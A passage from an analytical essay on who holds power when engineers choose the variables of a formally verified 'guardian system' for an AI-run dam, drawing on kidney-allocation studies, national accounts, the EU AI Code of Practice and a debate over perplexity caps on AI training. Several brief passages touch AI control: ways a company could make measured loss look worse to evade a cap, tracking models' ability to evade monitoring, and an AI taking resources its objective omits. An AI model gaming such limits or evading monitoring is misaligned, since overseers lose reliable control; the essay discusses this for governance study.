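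Knowing about an omission changes what the engineers can do with their power. They can't use the wetland as a bargaining chip while they know nothing about it, but once a fisherman complains, they could offer to add a variable for it if he drops his demand for a stricter flood limit. They also become more responsible for the omission. Fricker (2017), in *Evolving Concepts of Epistemic Injustice*, insists that people can be to blame for an injustice they did not commit deliberately, but an engineer who hears the complaint and does nothing has a much weaker excuse than one who never heard it.

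People who hold this power need not benefit from it. The engineers earn the same salary whether or not the wetland survives, while the company may gain from the extra electricity. An engineer who loves birds could use the same power against the wishes of most villagers, who want the land drained for farming, by adding a wetland variable with a high minimum built into its definition. He would have nothing to gain for himself.

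Not all such power is objectionable. Shields borrows his account of domination from the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who defines it as some people being able to determine the conditions of others' actions "without reciprocation". If the valley's elected council appointed the engineers, published their vocabulary and could order them to change it, the engineers would have legitimate authority over the model. But the villagers must be able to make their objections understood. Fricker (2013), in *Epistemic justice as a condition of political freedom?*, argues that people can be dominated because their objections are unintelligible to those who hear them. If the council's appeal form listed only the model's four quantities, the fishermen could not use it to appeal about the wetland.

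### Which designers have it, and when

The designers' power is best described as power over the agenda, but its extent depends on the institutions around the guardian system. If the system's approval is final, no one can correct for what the designers left out. If a regulator can reject an approved plan for reasons stated in ordinary language, the fishermen can take their objections there, although this helps little if the regulator always defers to the software. If the fishermen could hire their own modeller to add a variable, and the guardian system had to use it, the designers would lose most of their control over the vocabulary.

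The engineers may also have less of this power than their employer. If the company can order them to add or remove variables, they control only the details it doesn't notice or care about, which could well include the wetland.

The people who design the general language have a different kind of power. They may never have heard of the valley, and they can't single out a fisherman for harm or favour. But if they leave out comparisons between probabilities, no village that depends on their language can require exactly equal risk. Their power affects more places than the engineers' does, but it is much harder to direct at particular people. It is also harder to trace, because a villager who fails to get such a rule will probably blame the engineers.

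The other two concepts fit less often. Designers have power over a decision when they settle it inside a definition, as the engineers do when they set the threshold for "wet" at thirty hectares. They would gain power over what people want only after years of daily use of their categories, in a place where few people had any other way of talking about the river. Fishermen who are on the water every morning have plenty of their own words for it, so this power would probably affect their grandchildren before it affected them.

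## What happened where some people set the categories and others filled them in

Researchers and officials have often collected other people's judgments on forms they designed themselves. A few cases are documented well enough to show who set the categories, what the categories left out, how people noticed the gap and whether they fixed it. None involves a guardian system. People could still ignore a result they disliked, and no AI was searching thousands of plans for one that exploited the gap. The cases are therefore better evidence of how people choose and change categories than of how much damage a missing category would do once a machine enforced the others.

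### Whom a driverless car should spare

The Moral Machine is an online game about a driverless car whose brakes have failed. Each screen shows two possible accidents, and the player clicks on one to decide who dies. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

The researchers fixed nine factors in advance. A player's choice could depend on whether the car stayed on course, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were human, how many there were, whether they were crossing legally, and on their sex, age, fitness and social status. Awad and colleagues estimated how much each factor changed a character's chance of survival, averaged over the others. Players most strongly favoured humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old.

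The game did not let players answer that the car should ignore age. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported studies that offered equal treatment as a third answer. People overwhelmingly chose it for sex, age and status, although the original game had seemed to show that they wanted cars to favour women, the young and the rich.

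Nobody could have learned this from the game's averages. If 80 players in 100 wanted the car to ignore age and so clicked at random, while the other 20 always saved the younger person, the younger person would survive 60 per cent of the time. The figure would be the same if all 100 players slightly favoured the young. The real players' preference for the young was too strong for them to have been clicking at random. But someone who would rather the car ignored age may still choose by age when the game requires them to pick a victim.

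Awad and colleagues defended their work in a published reply. One point in favour of the original design is that a request for equal treatment doesn't settle what the car should do, because the car has to hit somebody. But staying on course whoever is in the way is a definite rule, and so is choosing at random. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had already ruled in 2017 that a car must not choose between victims by age, sex or physical constitution, but the Moral Machine gave players no way to express that rule.

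Bigman and Gray could add an answer option to their own studies but not to the 40 million decisions already collected by the Moral Machine. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) mentions two groups that trained AI models on those decisions to predict the judgments of individuals and of whole populations. Such a model can learn how people choose between victims, but it has no examples of anyone declining to choose.

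### Who should get the kidney

Keswani and colleagues wanted to know whether simple AI models can capture how people reason about a moral choice. In 2024 they interviewed 20 members of the American public, who imagined themselves on a hospital committee writing rules for allocating kidneys. The interviewers first asked which features of a patient should and should not count, and only then brought up features from their own list. Each participant then compared three pairs of patients, described by six features: years of life the patient would gain, number of dependents, obesity, weekly working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and past serious crimes.

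Almost everyone named age without prompting, but the comparisons gave no ages. They did give expected years of life, for which many participants had been using age as a proxy. Some participants also cared about smoking and drinking, which the comparisons left out. The comparisons did include working hours, which most participants wanted to ignore. The researchers had partly expected this, because earlier studies had found that people gave working hours little or no weight. A similar result would show that the new interviews were consistent with those studies.

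Answers to the open questions also showed that participants meant different things by the same feature. Some wanted to know how many dependents a patient had, some only whether there were any, and some whether the dependents were young. Some participants counted past drinking because they took it as a sign of how well the patient would look after a new kidney, and others because they held the patient responsible for the illness. A patient who drank heavily for years and then stopped might do well by the first standard and badly by the second. A model with a single variable for past drinking does not record which standard a participant was using.

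Half of the participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules. The interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average, and four participants counted waiting time only once it reached that range. This rule is sensible, but a linear model cannot represent it because it adds the same number of points for each year. If the second, third and fourth years add nothing, neither does the fifth. An engineer could fix the model by adding a variable for "has waited at least five years", but only if someone had told her about the threshold.

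Other participants ignored small differences to have fewer things to compare. No scoring system can reproduce some versions of this rule, such as ignoring any difference of less than three years of life and then favouring the patient with more dependents.

| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 12 | 1 |
| C | 14 | 0 |

She prefers A to B and B to C, because in both pairs the difference in years is too small to matter. But C would gain four more years than A, so she prefers C to A. No scores for the patients could match these preferences, because A's would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

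If a person's three preferences form a circle, a designer could reasonably say that she has made a mistake and ask her which one she wants to give up. Keswani and colleagues accept that a model should leave out noise, such as a slip in applying a rule the person believes in, but they want it to capture the rules people deliberately use to simplify a decision. Someone has to decide whether the circle is noise or the result of such a rule. If the software simply fits the closest set of scores, it treats the circle as noise without her knowing.

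A forced choice between patient A and patient B also records a hesitant answer in the same way as a firm one. Six of the 20 participants in Keswani and colleagues' study said they were unsure of some judgments, and four changed their opinions during the interview. Boerstler and colleagues, in *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), had asked the same people the same kidney questions ten times over two weeks, and found that they changed their answers to controversial questions 10 to 18 per cent of the time. Keswani and colleagues reused two of those difficult comparisons, and their participants split 14 to 6 on one and 12 to 8 on the other. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a follow-up that puts such dilemmas to language models, describes disagreement and hesitation as pervasive among people even in controlled experiments.

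Twenty interviews can show that people reason in these ways, but not how many do. The participants were not making real allocations, and they mostly described their reasons, which people can misreport. A linear model might also predict most of their choices well while getting the reasoning wrong. That could be good enough for a hospital that sees ordinary patients, but it is less reassuring for a guardian system, which has to cope with an AI that searches for exceptions.

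Of the 20 participants, 13 called AI potentially useful in kidney allocation, but 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight. The interviews didn't change how any hospital allocates kidneys, so they are evidence about how to discover an omission. The method took little effort, since the interviewers just asked people what mattered before showing them the list.

### Food deliveries in Pittsburgh

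In the kidney study, the public commented on features that researchers later modelled. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues went further and had stakeholders build the algorithm. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops to organisations that feed people. The charity's staff had been deciding which organisation got each delivery.

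The researchers drew up the list of factors from interviews with donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff. The list included travel time, the size of the organisation, poverty and access to food in the neighbourhood, and the time since the last donation. Each participant then had a personal model, either trained on their choices between pairs of recipients or built from rules they wrote. When a donation came in, every model ranked the possible recipients. A Borda count, which awards points for each place in a ranking, combined these rankings into a recommendation. The participants also discussed how much weight each group's votes should have.

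Most participants felt that their models represented their beliefs. The algorithm sent food to needier places than the staff had, with little or no extra driving. Building it also exposed inconsistencies in the staff's past decisions, so the exercise was useful even to the people who already had the power.

Participation in choosing the factors can clearly work, but the conditions here were unusually good. Adding a factor meant little more than adding a column to a table, whereas a new variable in a guardian system's model also needs rules for how it changes over time. Staff could overrule a bad recommendation, and a poor decision deprived someone of one delivery. The participants were limited to what the data recorded. Poverty, for example, was recorded as a neighbourhood rate, so two organisations in the same street could look equally needy even if one fed students and the other homeless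 families.

The researchers still chose the general method. Participants could say which factors mattered and how much, but the researchers' procedure turned each person's views into a ranking and added up the points in a Borda count. A volunteer who thought that no organisation should go a month without a delivery could write a rule that favoured those that had waited longest. She could not make it binding on everyone, because her rankings were only one set among many in the count.

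### Housework and forests in the national accounts

The System of National Accounts, first published by the UN in 1953, is the international standard for calculating gross domestic product (GDP). Economists and statisticians from international organisations draft it, the UN Statistical Commission adopts it, and national statisticians fill in the numbers. Governments took decades to make changes to it comparable to adding a factor, which a charity can do in an afternoon.

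The standard includes only activities within what is called the production boundary. Unpaid cooking, cleaning and child care for one's own household fall outside it. The economist Arthur Pigou pointed out a century ago that if a man marries his housekeeper and stops paying her, national income falls, even though she may be doing the same work.

Economists therefore knew about the omission from the beginning, but most regarded it as a curiosity. Marilyn Waring made it a political issue. As a member of parliament in New Zealand, she had chaired the public spending committee and found that the accounts gave no value to most of the work women did or to an unspoiled environment. In *If Women Counted* (1988), she described Tendai, a girl in Zimbabwe who gets up at four in the morning to fetch water and works until night. Economists' definitions did not count this as work, but they did count the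 job of Ben, an American serviceman who sits underground waiting for an order to fire a nuclear missile.

The 1993 revision moved part of Tendai's day inside the boundary by counting all goods that households produce for themselves, including the water and firewood they collect. It still excluded nearly all unpaid services. Its drafters argued that these services have little connection with markets and are very hard to value. They also said that counting them would make almost every adult self-employed, so the statistics would show almost no unemployment. This is a serious objection, because a central bank couldn't use such a figure to tell whether people can find jobs.

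Their solution was a satellite account, a set of tables separate from the main accounts. The UK's Office for National Statistics produced one that valued unpaid household services at £1.24 trillion for 2016, or about 63 per cent of GDP. The 2025 revision gives such accounts more prominence but still excludes unpaid household services from GDP.

National accounts have treated nature somewhat better. If a country fells a forest and sells the timber, the sale adds to GDP, and until 2025 the main accounts deducted nothing from national income for the lost trees. *Wasting Assets* (Repetto and colleagues, 1989) subtracted the depletion of oil, forests and soil from Indonesia's GDP, which reduced annual growth from 1971 to 1984 from 7.1 per cent to 4.0 per cent.

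The 2025 standard treats the depletion of natural resources as a cost of production, like wear on a machine. Suppose a logging company sells timber for 10 million dollars more than it spends on materials, while its machinery loses 1 million in value and it depletes 6 million worth of forest. This still adds 10 million to GDP, but it now adds only 3 million to net domestic product, instead of 9 million. A minister who looks only at GDP will notice no difference, although the new standard encourages governments to pay more attention to the net figure.

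Thirty-seven years after Waring's book, one of her two complaints has led to a change in the main accounts, but not in their best-known number. The delay came partly from statisticians' need to compare figures across countries and decades, not just from stubbornness. A guardian system could face the same problem if many dams shared one vocabulary. Governments can read a satellite account and act on it, but the guardian system would have no good equivalent, because a separate report on the wetland would not stop any plan.

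### The European list of systemic risks

Lists of harms can also shrink during drafting. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess "systemic risks". The Act defines these broadly to include large-scale harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets out how companies can meet this duty. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission's AI Office wrote it, with comments from nearly a thousand participants.

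Their first draft, in November 2024, named six types of systemic risk: cyber attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, in March 2025, companies had to assess only four. Automated AI research was no longer a separate entry. Discrimination had moved to a separate list of risks that companies might consider, which also included other threats to fundamental rights.

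Because the AI Office had published the drafts, anyone could compare them and see what had moved. A group of politicians who had helped negotiate the Act complained to the Commission that the draft made assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary, contrary to the law they had agreed. Reporters Without Borders, which wanted the code to deal with threats to reliable information, withdrew from the process.

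The final version, of July 2025, partly met these complaints. It keeps the same four risks that companies must treat as systemic, but companies must also look for other systemic risks in each of the areas the Act names, including fundamental rights. A company must therefore consider discrimination, though it makes the first judgment on whether discrimination is a systemic risk in its own model.

The shorter list is defensible because discrimination often arises when an employer or a bank uses a model for a particular purpose, and other European laws cover that. Some companies thought even the final code was too demanding. Meta refused to sign it and argued that it went far beyond the Act.

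Critics got a partial correction in about four months, far sooner than Waring did. They had published drafts to compare, a statute with a broader definition to cite, and allies in parliament. The correction was easy to write because the drafters could refer to "fundamental rights" in ordinary language and let people decide how to apply the term. A guardian system would need variables for who receives what treatment and why before anyone could add an equivalent rule.

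### Limits on AI measured in perplexity

A current dispute concerns the unit in which AI companies might agree to limit their own models. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed on 22 November that developers compare models by their perplexity. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If *p* with subscript *i* is the probability that a model gave to the token that actually came next at position *i*, then over *N* tokens

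$$\text{log-perplexity}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

Lower numbers mean better predictions. Researchers also call this quantity the pretraining loss, because they measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7. He wants developers to commit to common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", and to cross each one only after reaching a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He did not say where the first limit should be.

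Critics found a problem with the unit on the day the essay came out. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models give a passage the same probability, with a total loss of 130. A model that splits the passage into 130 tokens has a log-perplexity of 1.00, while one that splits it into 200 has a log-perplexity of 0.65, although it predicts the passage no better. A naive limit per token would therefore stop Anthropic sooner.

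People at OpenAI quickly replied that this was not yet a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokens was easy. Both points are fair. Davidmanheim answered that when people really want a common rule, they don't leave it to others to explain why it needs adjusting to be fair. OpenAI had no power to impose its measure on anyone, but by going first it set the terms of the discussion, and its rivals had to argue for changes.

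A larger omission is that the pretraining loss does not record improvement from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward models for solving problems, writing code and other tasks. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki listed this among four weaknesses of his own proposal. The other three were that companies are hard to compare, that the loss is not linked to practical tests of what a model can do, and that it is uncertain how low the loss can go.

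Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's data, published Anthropic's loss curve in return, and called loss an excellent research tool that has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. For the first drawback he used OpenAI's own models. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures, in which the capability score is Anthropic's internal version of an index by the research group Epoch AI:

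| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit on loss must treat the first three models alike, for the same reason the dam's specification must treat plans A and B alike. A limit of 0.89 would be worse, because it would block GPT-4.5 and allow o3, which scores higher. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.

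Other evidence also suggests that the omission is large. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observed that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found that among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52 per cent as fast as at the frontier for such models (confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). If that result carried over to the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is not sure that it would carry over, especially if a cap left companies with no other way to improve their models.

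Kaplan's second drawback is that a company could make its loss look worse without making the model any weaker, and so easily avoid the limit. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives any word containing Z a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the model's perplexity is infinite, however capable it is otherwise. An auditor would catch this trick at once, but might struggle with a company that had changed its training method for reasons that could be honest.

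A limit on pretraining would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of unintended behaviour. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his essay, states that Anthropic has thousands of environments for reinforcement learning and that evidence suggests flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, the limit would direct effort into the part of the danger it misses, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's machine takes resources from whatever its objective leaves out.

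Kaplan proposes tracking three things alongside loss: a capability score for the finished model, the model's ability to evade monitoring, and how far AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the figures. These measures cover more than loss alone, but somebody has to choose how to define them. A capability score depends on which tests go into it, and the score that ranks o3 above GPT-4.5 is Anthropic's own version of the index. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also published measures it chose itself, which cover AI's share of research work, the oversight of AI agents and the use of computing power.

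An incomplete measure may still be worth adopting. Larsen and colleagues judge that even a simple cap on perplexity would be good on balance if a reasonable third party administered it, because it would slow development somewhat and give people a standard to improve. They worry that it might crowd out better limits, but think this is unlikely to outweigh the benefit. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, instead preferred caps on computing power or delays before companies use new models.

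By 5 December the companies had not agreed on a measure. But the main omission had been public from the start, and within two weeks OpenAI's rival Anthropic had documented it with numbers. Anthropic could do this because it had its own loss curve and capability scores, and scientists whom OpenAI takes seriously. A fishing community that wanted to challenge a dam's model would probably have to rely on others for comparable data and credible scientists.

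## Do the designers outrank the stakeholders?

One party outranks another on a question if its choice limits the other's options and the other cannot do the same to it. The framers of a constitution outrank a legislature that cannot amend it. A chef also decides what diners can order, but if they can easily eat next door, their tastes limit what he can put on the menu, so he does not outrank them.

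A party can have great influence without outranking anyone. The villagers might set the permitted risk of drowning so low that the dam could hardly run, which would change the valley more than most of the engineers' decisions. But they would still be choosing among rules that can be written in the engineers' vocabulary. Outranking isn't always wrong, either, since most people are content for a constitution to outrank ordinary laws.

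### An argument in five premises

The argument that designers outrank stakeholders needs five premises:

1. A guardian system cannot enforce a rule that its representation cannot express.
2. The designers fix the representation before the stakeholders choose their rules.
3. The stakeholders cannot change the representation later at a cost comparable to what the designers paid to choose it.
4. The designers could reasonably have chosen a different representation.
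5. The stakeholders have no other effective way to protect what the representation leaves out, such as a veto, exit or the law.

If the designers choose first and the system can enforce only what they made expressible, their choice limits the stakeholders' options. If that choice is too hard to change and no other channel works, the stakeholders cannot limit the designers in return. The designers' discretion matters because without it the limit would come from the facts, and they would only be reporting it. All five conditions can hold for the wetland and fail for the risk of drowning, so the engineers may outrank the fishermen on the first question but not on the second.

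### Can people audit an omission?

The premise about expression is hard to deny for the dam's vocabulary, because no rule about the four numbers can protect the wetland from the bypass. The premise is weaker for the general language. ARIA wants that language to accept almost any space of states that meets a mild technical condition, even one with infinitely many dimensions. Such a language would exclude few subjects altogether, though it could still make some rules too long to read or too slow to check. The top layer adds no further limit, since the villagers can pick any threshold.

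Dalrymple and colleagues are much more hopeful about the political effects of the same design. They argue that it makes democratic oversight easier because outsiders can read a concrete specification and dispute it. The public can have little say over an AI system whose training and evaluation are opaque or secret. In other dangerous industries, a developer has to state every assumption behind its claim that a plant meets society's risk limits, and the regulator can challenge any of them.

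With a written model, the fishermen can see within a minute that none of its four quantities represents the wetland. That is an advantage over the likely alternative, a neural network trained to run the dam without any specification. Engineers who built one could neglect the wetland just as easily, and the fishermen would have no document in which to find the omission.

But a duty to state assumptions does little to show what a specification leaves out. A proof about drownings needs assumptions about rainfall, gates and flood walls, but perhaps none about fish, so a regulator could check every line, find nothing false, and might not notice that fish were left out.

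Someone who audits clauses can also compare each limit with the limits at other dams, and she has finished when she reaches the last one. To find an omission, she needs a list from somewhere else, such as a statute, another dam's model or a conversation with the fishermen, and there is always another source she could consult. This is harder with a large model. If AI agents had built one with 100,000 variables, the wetland might be in it under another name, or an expert might be able to calculate its area from groundwater levels.

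ARIA wants auditing tools that bring edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions to people's attention. To show that the dam's model leaves out the wetland, a tool could look for two plans that the model treats alike but a villager would not. Plans A and B are identical in the model, so the tool could not tell them apart by searching it and would need satellite photographs or a richer model of the river. The fishermen could then show a regulator two plans with the same record but very different photographs, and the omission would be about as easy to dispute as a clause.

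### Who may extend the language and the model

The designers can leave the representation open to change. ARIA's meta-ontology would let people add modelling languages later, and its planned database would store models with their version histories, so people could develop separate branches and merge them. The tools are open source or permissively licensed by default. A fisherman's niece could copy the dam's model, add the wetland on her own branch and prove things about it without anyone's permission. But she could do this only if the company had published the model, and ARIA allows some parts of applications to stay proprietary.

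However, only one version of the code controls the dam's gates. In most open-source projects, anyone can propose a change, but a few maintainers decide what goes into the official version. At the dam, the company or the regulator also decides which version the guardian system runs. Programmers who fall out with the maintainers can copy the code and start a rival project. The fishermen can copy it too, but their version won't control the gates unless the company or the regulator chooses to run it.

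If the fishermen's branch requires thirty hectares of wetland in August and the company's branch requires a full reservoir, the planned database could identify the constraint that merging them would violate, but someone would still have to decide which branch to change. The database would also keep abandoned branches, so a later auditor could check whether anyone had proposed a wetland variable. ARIA lists the governance of the toolkit among its open questions.

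AI systems may do much of the work of extending the vocabulary. In ARIA's interview about the change of direction in 2025, Dalrymple said he wanted a toolkit that AI systems could extend on their own. If they added variables every day, the vocabulary would no longer be fixed in advance, but villagers who met twice a year might not recognise it at their next meeting.

So whether the premise about timing holds for the domain vocabulary depends on policy, because a company can ask the fishermen before its engineers settle on the variables. The premise is stronger for the general language, which has to exist before anyone can write a model in it. It does not apply to the thresholds, which the stakeholders choose last.

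### What it costs to change the vocabulary later

Suppose the company agrees to add the wetland. The villagers have already written rules in the old vocabulary, and these now have to apply to the new model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) deals with the same problem for an AI whose goals refer to a model it has since replaced. The method is to map each state of the new model back to the old one and apply the old goal there. If *t* is the map, φ the old rule and *s* a state of the new model, the translated rule is

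$$\varphi'(s)=\varphi(t(s)).$$

When the engineers only add a variable, *t* deletes it from the description, and every rule about drowning keeps its meaning. The old proofs also still hold if the wetland doesn't affect the other four numbers. If it does, for example by soaking up floodwater, the engineers have to redo them.

Redrawing categories causes more trouble. Suppose the new model counts drownings by stretch of river instead of by village, and one stretch borders both villages. A drowning there could belong to either village's count, so *t* has to return probabilities, perhaps 70 per cent for the lower village and 30 per cent for the upper. The 2011 paper's method would choose the map that makes the two models' predictions match as closely as possible. That is sensible for a machine that has to keep working, but villagers who negotiated separate limits might prefer to count the drowning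 against both.

AI should make all this easier. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to propose specifications, criticise them and find cases where two of them differ, which would help the fishermen as much as the engineers. ARIA also asked for a language in which a small change to a model requires only a small change to the proofs. But no AI can supply ten years of water levels that nobody measured, and the engineers could have installed the extra gauges cheaply when they built the dam.

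Shared specifications also make it relatively more expensive to depart from the standard vocabulary. Dalrymple and colleagues see a benefit in reusing specifications, because once people have found satisfactory ones, builders can check new AI systems against them at a much lower marginal cost. This is good for safety because it gives companies less reason to skip the checks. But a village that wants to add a wetland variable has to pay for the whole addition, while one that accepts the standard vocabulary pays almost nothing.

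Changes to the general language affect even more people. If the maintainers add a new kind of sentence without changing what the old ones mean, every existing proof stays valid. But every user then has to trust a longer proof checker, including people who will never need the new sentence, so the maintainers have a legitimate reason to refuse a request from a single valley. By contrast, the villagers need only a vote and another run of the verifier to change a threshold.

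### Do the facts dictate the categories?

An engineer could object that she never chose her categories, because reservoirs have levels and people drown regardless of the words anyone uses. Philosophers have long held that some ways of dividing up the world are better than others, and Plato compared dividing it well to carving an animal at its joints. In 2010 Barry Smith and Werner Ceusters defended a version of this view, which they called ontological realism, for scientific databases. They argued that an ontology should represent the kinds of things that exist according to the best current science, rather than its users' concepts. Laboratories can then combine their data because their labels refer to the same things.

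The philosopher of biology John Dupré agrees that kinds are real but thinks there are many overlapping ways to sort things into them, and the right one depends on the purpose. Botanists long classed garlic with the lilies, but that grouping doesn't help a cook. Even a strict realist leaves the engineers some discretion over what to include, because the dam's four quantities and the wetland are all real, and a list of everything real would never end.

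The AI safety researcher John Wentworth makes a more specific claim. According to his natural abstraction hypothesis, most human concepts summarise the information about one part of the world that is relevant to distant parts, and a wide range of minds converge on approximately the same concepts. *Natural Abstractions*, a critical summary of his work, separates this claim about minds from his mathematical account of what such concepts are.

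The mathematics has since become clearer. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations but may explain them with different hidden variables. Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent if

$$X_1\perp X_2\mid\Lambda\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2).$$

The first condition means once Alice knows Λ, she can learn nothing more about either observation from the other. The second means she could work out Λ from either observation alone. Gauges at opposite ends of the reservoir roughly meet both conditions if Λ is the water level. Each gauge shows the level, and only local waves otherwise affect its reading.

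Wentworth and Lorell prove that Bob's variable must then determine Alice's, as long as his also fully accounts for the connection between the two observations. Whatever the gauges have in common has to pass through Bob's variable, and that includes the water level. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no other kind of variable has this guarantee, because Bob could always use one of the raw observations as his explanation. So if the company hired two rival teams that predicted the gauges equally well, both would have a variable that determines the water level, whatever they called it. Some observations have no natural latent, and most interesting natural latents are only approximate, so it matters that the result tolerates small errors.

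This limits the designers' discretion, and it may help the fishermen. Different parts of the wetland dry out together, so its wetness is probably a natural latent for measurements taken there, and the engineers could not dismiss it as a concept the locals made up. But the theorem applies only to observations that both agents already make predictions about. The engineers put no gauges in the wetland, and the theorem gives them no reason to add any.

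### Whether separately trained models agree on concepts

Neural networks offer a way to test whether different minds converge. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) reviews evidence that networks with different designs, tasks and kinds of data develop similar internal representations, and that the similarity grows as networks get larger and perform better. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that such networks are converging on a shared model of reality, an idea they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

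Gröger, Wen and Brbić narrowed this claim in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). They found that the usual measures can give larger networks higher similarity scores even if their representations are unrelated. They corrected for this by shuffling the items to measure how much similarity arises by chance. Most of the apparent convergence on overall structure then disappeared, but the networks still represented the same items as close neighbours.

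*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objected that this compared two different things, since the measures of overall structure depended on distances and the measure of neighbours did not. When it ignored distances at both scales, it also found convergence on the links that hold a whole collection together. The agreement weakened as it required the distances to match more closely.

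Fine detail is another weak point. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, compared an image model with a language model on pictures and their captions. The two models agreed on 13.5 per cent of each item's ten nearest neighbours when there were 1,024 pairs to choose from, but on only 0.8 per cent when there were 15 million. In a small collection, both may match a car to the only other car, whereas in a large one the image model finds a car in the same pose and the language model finds a caption about the same make. Ten neighbours out of 15 million is a much stricter test than ten out of 1,024, and agreement held steady when the number of neighbours grew with the collection. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

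Shared representations may not lead to shared reasoning either. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave language models 800 reasoning problems and scored how similar their internal states were. Similarity averaged 0.875 in the layers before a probe could detect whether a model would answer correctly, and 0.274 after that. The high figure is weak evidence of shared learning, though, because untrained networks scored higher on the same measure than trained ones (0.864 versus 0.612).

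Researchers can also compare individual concepts with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into a long list of features, many of which people can interpret. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, repeatedly trained one on the same model and data, changing only the random starting point. In one case, with about 131,000 features, only 30 per cent were shared across runs. They recommend treating the list as a useful way to divide up the network's activity, not as a universal inventory of what the model uses.

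Two lists can also work nearly equally well even when few of their entries match. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues found in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) that autoencoders trained on 5 million tokens preserved a network's behaviour nearly as well as ones trained on 500 million. In one setting, however, only 2 per cent of the features closely matched those of the larger run, compared with 29 per cent after training on 50 million tokens.

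*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on the other side. The researchers trained a single list of features for four small language models from different families, and it retained 96.6 per cent of the variance that separate lists explained. But the training method rewarded the models for sharing features, so the result shows that a common vocabulary is possible with little loss of explained variance, not how many other vocabularies would have worked as well.

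On this evidence, two competent teams would probably both recognise rivers, villages and wetlands, but they might well draw the boundaries differently, with one counting a wetland as wet at twenty hectares and the other at thirty. Some of the agreement may also come from people, since networks learn from overlapping collections of human text and pictures. The choice of general language depends even less on the facts. In its call, ARIA welcomed eleven mathematical approaches, from string diagrams to probabilistic temporal logics, and was open to others.

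### Which harms should count

Even complete agreement on predictive concepts would not settle which harms matter. Suppose the reservoir could flood either of two fields with the same soil, slope and drainage, and one of them is an old burial ground. A model could predict the river without distinguishing between the fields. To predict the villagers' behaviour as well, it would need the distinction, because they would protest against flooding the burial ground. But people who will be born in fifty years cannot protest today, so a model could predict everyone's behaviour today perfectly without representing what those future people stand to lose. Even if the model does distinguish between the fields, someone still has to decide which one to flood.

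In *Sackett v. EPA* (2023), for example, the US Supreme Court held that the Clean Water Act protects only wetlands with a continuous surface connection to larger bodies of water. Ecologists identify wetlands by their water, soil and plants. The judges had no new facts about wetlands, but their reading of the statute removed protection from many places that an ecologist would still call wetlands.

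Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen disagreed about who should decide what counts. Both think a society should judge how well people live by their capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be, not just by their incomes. Nussbaum drew up a list of ten central capabilities that every government should secure up to some threshold, including life, bodily health, play and being able to live in relation to animals, plants and the world of nature. An engineer who used her list as a checklist would have had to ask about the wetland before any fisherman complained.

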